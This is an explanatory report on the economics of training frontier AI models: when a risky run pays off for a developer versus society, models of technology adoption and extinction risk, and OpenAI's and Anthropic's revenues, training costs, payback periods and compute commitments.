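The developer should train the model if it cares only about its own money, but everyone else should prefer that it did not. If serious harm became more likely and the disappointing outcome became less likely by the same amount, the developer would still expect to profit until the risk of serious harm reached about 7 per cent. With the full harm counted, the run stops being worthwhile at about 0.75 per cent. Between those two figures, the developer can expect to profit from a run that is expected to leave society worse off.

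A real developer risks more than having to pay damages. Customers may leave, staff may resign and governments may intervene. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives each developer another reason to avoid causing an accident, but much of the backlash would fall on its competitors, however careful they had been.

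Even if developers had to pay for all the harm, some might still go ahead, because developers may disagree about how likely the harm is. In the example, a developer that would have to pay the whole $100 billion but put the risk at 0.5 per cent would go ahead, because it would still expect to gain about $0.25 billion. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a tax equal to the expected harm falls short partly because developers hold different beliefs about the risks and a regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

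So far the example counts harm to other people but no benefit to them. Customers usually value a product at more than its price, and others gain when competitors copy it or build on it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States captured only about 2.2 per cent of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The example's result would change even if other people's share of the gains were far smaller than this implies. If a successful model brought them $0.51 billion in benefits that the developer could not charge for, society would break even on average. At $1 billion, society's average loss of $0.255 billion would become an average gain of $0.245 billion.

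Nordhaus's percentage is not a reliable estimate for a single run, because it is an average over decades of technical progress of every kind and he worked from productivity data, which leave out most harms to third parties. Applying it directly would make the uncaptured benefits enormous and the run clearly worthwhile for society. Some of a developer's revenue may also be money that customers would otherwise have spent on a rival's similar model, which is no gain to society. Even with the extra $1 billion of benefits, the total turns negative again if the probability of serious harm is 1.25 per cent instead of 1, and no forecast of a new model's abilities is precise enough to distinguish between those two probabilities.

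### How fast should a society adopt a risky technology?

The example treats the decision as a single bet, but society can also adopt a technology gradually and learn about it along the way. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly it should adopt one. In the paper's model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's power, and some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will happen.

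When the new technology is as well suited to a sector as the old one, the sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's annual output with the new and old technologies, and these outputs grow at rates g_N and g_O. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the annual rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss if the sector is stuck with the new technology, which equals the old output it gives up plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new output. In the bracket, d is the damage as a multiple of new output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

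The paper's example assumes a 20 per cent probability that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, leaves half of the adopting sectors stuck and does damage worth between one and five times their output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. With these values, the formula gives the best share of sectors to have switched if no disaster has happened yet.

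| Years | Probability the technology is dangerous | Best share adopted, new technology growing 2.6% a year | Best share adopted, growing 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

After the early years, the better technology should spread more slowly. Its potential damage also grows faster, and a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of its benefit because so much of that benefit lies in the distant future.

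Companies switch too early if they count only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, companies count only the square root of the damage, so damage of four times output counts as twice output. By the same formula, they would complete the switch after about 30 years in the slower-growing case, when about 43 would be best, and after about 40 years in the faster one, when about 59 would be best. They may also adopt the technology for the wrong uses first, since the most harmful uses can be profitable. The paper's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could damage democracy while making money for social media platforms.

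The results depend heavily on the assumption that damage would be large. If the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. There is some reason to doubt this, because people have discovered several abilities of language models only by using them. If learning requires use, some early adoption is worth the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

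All the damage in this analysis comes from using the technology, so the analysis gives no direct reason against training a larger model without releasing it. That would change if a model could cause harm before its release.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a harm from which nobody recovers. In his simplest model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g but carries a probability δ of human extinction. The best policy is to continue until

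v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the level c. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and the gamble less attractive. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at roughly $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v(c) starts at about 6. He assumes that AI would raise growth to 10 per cent a year, which he describes as giving it the benefit of the doubt. With an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10.

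How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a fixed upper limit.

| γ | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
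| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At a risk of 2 per cent a year, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, whichever of these values of γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Adding one percentage point to the risk therefore changes the answer from 40 years of extraordinary growth to none, and nobody has measured what the risk is.

The ceiling on well-being limits how much extinction risk is worth taking, even if AI could make people unimaginably rich. With γ at 2, Jones's figures put well-being at 6 today and cap it at 7. Unlimited consumption would add only a sixth, which would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most one in seven. But if AI also cured diseases and reduced mortality, people would gain years of life, which are also what extinction would take away, and the ceiling would not limit that gain. Jones finds that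 this could make even large risks worth taking.

The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. With γ still at 2, somebody who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. At a 2 per cent annual risk, that person would want to run the AI for a while, but the average American would not. Most people who finance frontier developers consume far more than average, so on these assumptions they should be among the most reluctant. They invest anyway, which suggests that they think the risk is much lower than 2 per cent, or that they expect others to build the technology regardless.

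## Does a model earn back what it cost?

Outsiders find it hard to check whether models earn more than they cost, because developers report revenue and costs only for the whole company, if at all. The best evidence comes from estimates of OpenAI's finances in 2024 and 2025 and from Anthropic's prospectus.

### What goes into the cost

People who quote the cost of a model usually mean the cost of its final training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, or roughly a thousandfold over eight years. Chips and research staff were the largest expenses, while energy was only a few per cent of the total. If the trend continued, the biggest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

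Before the final run, a developer also pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models it never releases. Its R&D compute is the total of these and the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The company also had to pay its staff, serve its users and sell its products. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, cite press reports of those costs for the same year, and the two sets of figures together give a rough breakdown of OpenAI's spending.

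| OpenAI in 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5bn |
| Other R&D compute | $4.5bn |
| Serving (inference and hosting) | $2.4bn |
| Salaries, without stock awards | $0.7bn |
| Administration | $0.6bn |
| Sales and marketing | $0.3bn |
| **Total** | **$9.0bn** |

Revenue was about $4 billion, enough to pay for everything except the R&D compute. Final training runs made up about 6 per cent of the total.

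OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu looked for other companies to compare it with. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, which makes it possible to estimate the training compute of each one and convert it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

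Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu's results are approximate, because the same run could cost anything from $1.2 million to $5.6 million across their main ranges of 15 to 35 per cent for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price.

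| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $480m |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | $32m |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | $27m |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, about which the company disclosed too little for a precise estimate. When Denain and Wu leave out the whole Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 per cent, but that is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo's development. The ratios measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Even so, three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the models they released.

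The cost of any single model therefore depends partly on which experiments are counted. A failed experiment may help developers avoid the same mistake in a later model, and a successful one may improve every model that follows. Almost any model will look profitable if an analyst counts only the final training run, but the same model could look ruinous if the analyst includes every experiment the company ever paid for.

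### How long the money takes to come back

Once an analyst has settled on a development cost, the time needed to recover it is

months to recover = development cost ÷ (monthly revenue × margin after serving and selling)

Serving margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying customers. The margin in the formula also subtracts the cost of winning those customers, including advertising, free access and fees to companies that resell the model.

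Whether a model earns back what it cost depends partly on how long customers keep paying for it. Suppose a model cost $6 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month, half of which is left after the costs of serving and selling it. The developer would need 12 months to recover its money. If customers kept paying for 18 months, it would get back $9 billion, but if a better model displaced this one after six months, it would get back only $3 billion.

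A frontier model has to earn back its cost before customers move to something better, whereas software companies can often sell a product for years with modest updates. So Sevilla and colleagues compare a frontier model to infrastructure that depreciates very quickly.

### The GPT-5 estimate

GPT-5 is the best-studied case. Sevilla and colleagues could not separate its revenue from that of OpenAI's other products, so they treated everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its leading model as one bundle. They dated that period from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's on 11 December, about four months. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming exponential growth between those figures, Sevilla and colleagues estimated revenue of $6 billion for the period.

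The team estimated that inference for free and paying users cost about $4 billion, based on an estimate for all of 2025 and these four months' share of the year's revenue. Staff who ran and sold the products cost about $1 billion, mostly in shares, while sales and marketing cost $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion. These figures date from March 2026, when the team raised its estimate for inference and lowered the one for marketing.

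Subtracting only the inference cost leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or roughly 30 per cent of revenue. When the team varied its assumptions, the 90 per cent interval for this margin was 25 to 45 per cent. After staff, marketing and administration costs, but before R&D, the bundle roughly broke even. Under a deal with Microsoft, OpenAI reportedly gave it about 20 per cent of its revenue. Including that share would have turned the result into a loss, but the team left it out because it divides the proceeds between two companies and is not a cost of running models.

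They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on R&D in 2025. For GPT-5's development cost, they counted only the spending in the four months between the April release of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and the launch of GPT-5. That came to about $5 billion, compared with a gross profit of $2 billion. Even a 45 per cent margin, the top of the range, would have produced a gross profit of only $2.7 billion.

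By the payback rule, OpenAI would have needed about 13 months to recover the $5 billion, with monthly revenue of $1.5 billion and 25 per cent of that left after inference and marketing. GPT-5 had four months to earn the money back, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

The four-month lifespan is open to dispute. Sevilla and colleagues ended it at GPT-5.2 because that model apparently had a new architecture and a later knowledge cutoff, which suggests that OpenAI had trained it from scratch. If GPT-5.2 reused much of the earlier work, that work went on earning money after December. The team acknowledges that the R&D behind GPT-5 probably also helped with later models. But counting only four months of R&D understated GPT-5's costs, since the model must have benefited from years of earlier research. They conclude that the bundle lost money over its life but may still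 have been a good investment, since a model that loses money can attract customers and help the company raise money for the next one.

### Each model as a separate business

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have given a more favourable account. As Sevilla and colleagues summarise it, each model earns enough to cover its own R&D, but the company loses money because it is already paying for a much more expensive successor. On this view, the losses are a sign of growth and would disappear if the company stopped increasing its spending.

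On paper, a model can earn back what it cost. Suppose each model returns twice its development cost the year after it is developed, after subtracting the costs of serving and selling it. Suppose also that each year's model costs five times as much as the last, until the fourth year, when the company spends the same amount as in the third.

| Year | Surplus from the current model | Cost of developing the next one | Company's result |
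|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1bn | −$1bn |
| 2 | $2bn | $5bn | −$3bn |
| 3 | $10bn | $25bn | −$15bn |
| 4 | $50bn | $25bn | +$25bn |

Every model in the table earns twice what it cost to develop, yet the company's losses grow until the year it stops scaling up. In general, if a model earns m times its development cost and its successor costs g times as much to develop, the model is profitable when m is greater than 1, but the company, which is also paying for the successor, is profitable only when m is greater than g. In the table, m is 2 and g is 5. For GPT-5, the estimate above puts m at about 0.4, so OpenAI would have lost money on that bundle even if it had not been planning a larger model.

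The favourable account holds only if m stays above 1 as models become more expensive. Each model must then bring in a surplus several times that of the last, even though, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged, developers cannot predict which applications will succeed. Customers must also keep using each model long enough for it to earn that surplus. The development cost has to include failed experiments and unreleased models, since these must be paid for too.

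The fourth year of the table also assumes that the company can hold its spending steady without losing customers. If rivals keep scaling up, the company's next model may be worse than theirs and earn much less than twice its cost. Part of the cost of developing a successor is then a cost of keeping current customers, and treating all of it as a separate investment makes the current model look more profitable than it is.

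### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which contains the prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. The document is preliminary, and the commission does not vouch for its figures. An outside auditor has checked the figures for 2023 to 2025 but not those for 2026, because such a filing requires audits only of full-year accounts.

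*Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) gives audited revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Over the same years, the operating loss grew from $551 million to $2.98 billion and then $8.06 billion. The last figure includes $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright case brought by authors. Revenue and losses would rise together if Amodei's account were right, but they could also do so at a company that lost money on every model. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much revenue is left after the cost of serving the models.

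Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates this for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The operating losses below come from TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | Anthropic, unaudited |
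| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | Anthropic, unaudited |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | Anthropic, unaudited |
| Free access, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Serving margin | 12% | 85% | Calculated from the accounts |
| Operating loss | $2.1bn | $0.69bn | Anthropic, unaudited |

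Anthropic does not report how much of its compute spending goes to training. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving customers and the most that free access could have cost from the total, which leaves at least $5.93 billion. That sum includes Anthropic's own use of Claude as well as training and research, so not all of it is development cost.

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. In the first half of 2026, 66 per cent of revenue, or about $10.7 billion, was left after partner fees and marketing. The company still made an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its remaining costs must have been about $11.4 billion. At least $5.9 billion of that was compute for training, research and internal use, which leaves at most $5.5 billion for staff and everything else.

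The audited accounts give an upper limit on the development cost to use in the payback rule. Anthropic's total operating expenses in 2025, calculated by adding its operating loss to its revenue, were about $12.6 billion. Much of that went on serving customers and on the Bartz settlement. Even if all of it counted as the cost of developing the models Anthropic sold in early 2026, the company would have recovered it in about seven months, because its surplus after serving and selling costs averaged $1.8 billion a month in the first half of 2026. Compute alone cost Anthropic $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, and recovering that amount would have taken about four months.

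Anthropic's 2024 spending, about $3.4 billion, brought a much worse return. Sevilla and colleagues report that in December 2025 the company was projecting a gross margin of around 40 per cent, or a gross profit of $1.8 billion on 2025 revenue. That would have covered the development costs only if nearly half of the 2024 spending had gone on other things. The 2024 models therefore probably did not pay for themselves within a year, though the 2025 models probably did.

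Both calculations are crude because they match a whole year's spending with the next year's revenue, and some of the revenue in early 2026 came from models that Anthropic was still developing that year. Still, the calculations suggest that Amodei's account became much more plausible for his own company between 2025 and 2026. They cannot show whether any particular model made a profit.

Timing may also partly explain the 85 per cent serving margin. Anthropic told investors that it had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that demand consistently exceeded its supply of compute. When demand surged, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware infers that a lack of supply, as well as better efficiency, held serving costs down.

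The following quarter supports this caution. After Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September and an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts, and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026) put total compute spending at $9.9 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute fell back to about $1.72. Anthropic expected to use more short-term compute in the near future.

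### Adjusted profits and the $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" operating profit, which was $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026 and about $2.5 billion for the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) reports that the third-quarter figure leaves out $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions. Adding these back turns the $567 million loss into a profit of about $2.46 billion. These two items account for the whole difference, so the cost of training models is still subtracted from the adjusted profit.

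The charitable contributions have little to do with whether a model earns back its cost. Pay in shares, however, belongs in the cost of developing a model, even though the company pays no cash. Researchers would presumably want more cash if they received no shares, and existing shareholders bear the cost when the company issues new ones.

Gross and serving margins, by contrast, leave out training costs. In September, Dina (2026) made this point about an 80 per cent margin in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*. A company that keeps 80 cents of every dollar after serving its customers still loses money if it spends 90 cents on R&D.

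Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 drew more attention than any other figure, but it is almost no help in judging training costs. About $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares then worth $1 billion. If the company's value triples, the shares are worth $3 billion, and the company has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss although it has paid nothing. Anthropic's charge grew because investors thought the company was worth more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the charge reached $34.3 billion in 2025, up from $5.4 billion the year before and $1 billion in 2023.

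Most of the remaining net loss also came from outside the operating business. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports a further $10.4 billion of other expenses for the nine months to September, mainly because of how Anthropic accounts for its financing agreements with partners. The operating loss for those nine months, which includes training, was $1.26 billion. Anthropic's reserves in June 2026 were also only about $9.4 billion less than the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to figures that thezvi quotes.

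### OpenAI's figures for comparison

OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times, so it has not had to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's. The most complete figures for comparison are those Sevilla and colleagues collected for 2025. They put OpenAI's revenue at about $13.1 billion and its inference costs at about $8.8 billion, a gross margin of 33 per cent. After the $15 billion they estimate it spent on R&D, OpenAI would have been $10.7 billion short before paying for sales or administration.

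That 33 per cent is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 85, because OpenAI's inference bill includes the cost of serving hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying, while Anthropic's serving cost covers only paying customers. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, which implies a serving margin of about 66 per cent. If free access is included for Anthropic, its margin is still at least 81 per cent.

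The remaining gap exists partly because the figures come from different dates. Anthropic's serving margin was only 12 per cent in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's may also have improved since then. OpenAI could also earn more from its free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that advertising to some of them might add $2 billion to $15 billion a year.

### What shortens a model's life

A rival's release can quickly end a model's commercial life because customers can easily leave. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so if a few of them switched, a model could take noticeably longer to earn back its cost. When customers move to the same company's next model instead,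 the old model stops earning, but the company keeps the revenue, and some of the earlier R&D continues to generate income.

Competition may have slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. Revenue grew by 47 per cent, compared with 144 per cent in the quarter before, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). thezvi mostly blamed Anthropic's models, which many users disliked at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and expected the better-received Claude Opus 5.5 to reverse the slowdown. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation. Anthropic said that customers wanted more than it could supply, which suggests a shortage of chips. One quarter of results cannot settle which explanation is right, but the answer matters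 for the payback rule because a shortage of chips delays revenue, while a better rival may take it permanently.

Falling prices slow the recovery of a model's development cost even when customers stay. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. In September, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, while preserving its margins. But the same percentage margin on a smaller bill yields fewer dollars, and the development cost is fixed. If customers pay 40 per cent less per task, they must run two-thirds more tasks for the model to bring in the same monthly surplus.

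A model may well earn back what it cost. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes argues that Anthropic's revenue can grow while prices fall, as long as usage grows faster than the price per token declines. He cites July data from Vercel, a software company that offers Claude to developers, in which the number of tokens rose by 59 per cent and spending by 37 per cent. Those figures imply that the average price per token fell by about 14 per cent. Lower serving costs also help, but rivals that achieve the same savings can cut prices again.

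Developers have reason to keep cutting prices, because they have already paid for development and cannot get that money back by refusing to sell. Any price above the cost of serving the model brings in something, so a developer that is losing customers may do better to accept a price that will never repay its investment. If several developers do this, prices fall towards the cost of serving and none of them recovers its R&D spending. Sevilla and colleagues think developers can avoid this, because customers may have few alternatives when there are only a handful of suppliers, and because developers can specialise, as Anthropic has done in coding.

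Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, add to the pressure because any company with enough chips can sell access to one without having to recover the development cost. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In the cyber tests covered by The Decoder, they matched what frontier models had achieved four months earlier. Both lags are based on test scores, and customers may stay longer with a model that is more reliable or already part of their software.

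Followers can also develop models more cheaply. Most R&D compute goes on finding out what works, and a company that can learn this from published papers, rumours or a rival's finished product can skip many of the experiments. It can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect if it had skipped experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu do not regard this as strong evidence, because the comparison covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

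Anthropic would have needed seven months to recover everything it spent in 2025, which is a cautious measure. If a free-to-download rival caught up in four months, Anthropic would have to move its customers to a newer model before then, or keep charging more than the cost of serving for about three months afterwards.

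## How do financing and long contracts affect the pace?

A developer must commit to much of its compute long before it knows how many customers it will have, and it often has to pay whether or not it uses the chips. This leaves it little room to adjust its spending as revenue comes in, which it might want to do if it needs to recover its costs before a rival catches up.

### Why developers order compute so early

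Before a data centre opens, someone has to find a site, get permits and a large power connection, put up the building and install chips that the manufacturer may not have made yet. Anthropic therefore buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In October 2026, for example, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. Deliveries begin in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

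Anthropic has placed orders far larger than its revenue could support at the time. When it announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). By May 2026 the annual rate had passed $47 billion. Anthropic could not have known this would happen when it made the plan, and a wrong guess in either direction is expensive. A developer may pay for chips that nobody needs, or it may run short and have to turn customers away or rent chips at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

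### How a binding contract changes later decisions

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. Mint's *Explained* reports that if Anthropic uses less than that, it must pay Amazon the difference, and that it can leave only if Amazon materially breaches the contract.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to start a three-month training run on chips that cost $500 million a month. It expects the model to bring in $1.2 billion after all other costs. If it could hand the chips back, cancelling would save $1.5 billion, so it should cancel. If it has to pay for the chips anyway and has no other use for them, cancelling would lose it the $1.2 billion, so it should go ahead, even though the run would not have justified ordering the chips.

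Economists call a payment that can no longer be avoided or recovered a sunk cost. A long contract for chips also makes a pause more expensive, since the developer loses what the chips would have earned and still has to pay for them. But this applies only after the developer has signed. A developer that expected to have to pause, perhaps because a new law was coming, could order less or pay extra for the right to cancel.

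### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Tom's Hardware lists the main agreements in Anthropic's October prospectus. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom produces.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases, from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
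| Amazon | At least $110bn | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only for a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
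| AMD | Expected to exceed $20bn | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125bn to $150bn, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payments depend on delivery |

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, gives it more freedom than its other contracts. At full delivery, the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute bill in the third quarter, which averaged $3.3 billion a month. From 2027 Anthropic could therefore give up a great deal of compute within a few months, although it would still owe most of the payments under its other contracts.

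Journalists have published very different totals for these commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the largest, taken from Anthropic's filing of 10 November. It is more than three times the smallest, which appears in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. The Wall Street Journal's figure, quoted by thezvi, and a Reuters figure in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* fall between the two. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) includes another total, from the New York Times.

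| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $265.6bn | IBTimes UK | Fixed or minimum purchases agreed by the end of June 2026, without equipment leases such as Broadcom's |
| About $450bn | thezvi | Cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable |
| At least $518bn | CNA | Agreements with six suppliers in an earlier, confidential prospectus |
| Up to $807bn | Muppidi and Hirsch | Contracts listed in the October prospectus, at their highest possible value |
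| $900.9bn | Observer | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, some of which run to 2045 |

Much of the $265.6 billion probably falls due after June 2030, the end date IBTimes UK gives. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft already came to $252.5 billion in the earlier prospectus, and those contracts run until 2033 or 2036. About 80 per cent of the $518 billion is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The $807 billion is much less firm, because it includes the whole SpaceXAI contract and up to $150 billion of payments that depend on what suppliers deliver.

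Anthropic's $900.9 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed dollar commitment, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of that total, $451.2 billion, is for leases that had not begun by the end of September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a post by a small site that tracks such contracts. Anthropic can end some of these leases, and others depend on conditions such as the landlord getting financing or permits.

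Anthropic can afford the early payments. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and began that year with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

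The later payments depend on revenue growth. Mint reports that about half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about $117 billion a year after September 2027. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. It would have to grow by about 70 per cent just to equal these payments, with nothing left for staff or marketing. Anthropic would reach that level quickly if it kept growing at its recent rate, but a developer that let its products fall behind for a year or two might not.

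### What OpenAI has agreed to pay

Outsiders have to piece together OpenAI's commitments from suppliers' filings and company announcements. Excluding data-centre leases, AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Oracle accounts for $300 billion of OpenAI's total, Microsoft for $250 billion and Amazon for $138 billion. The public documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel these three contracts.

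OpenAI has changed its computing plans more than once. In 2025 Altman said the company was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras*. (Developers measure data centres by the power they draw, and one gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 American homes.) In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion, and a presentation in July raised it to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). A source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's revenue had reached $50 billion a year, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports, so OpenAI too is counting on growth.

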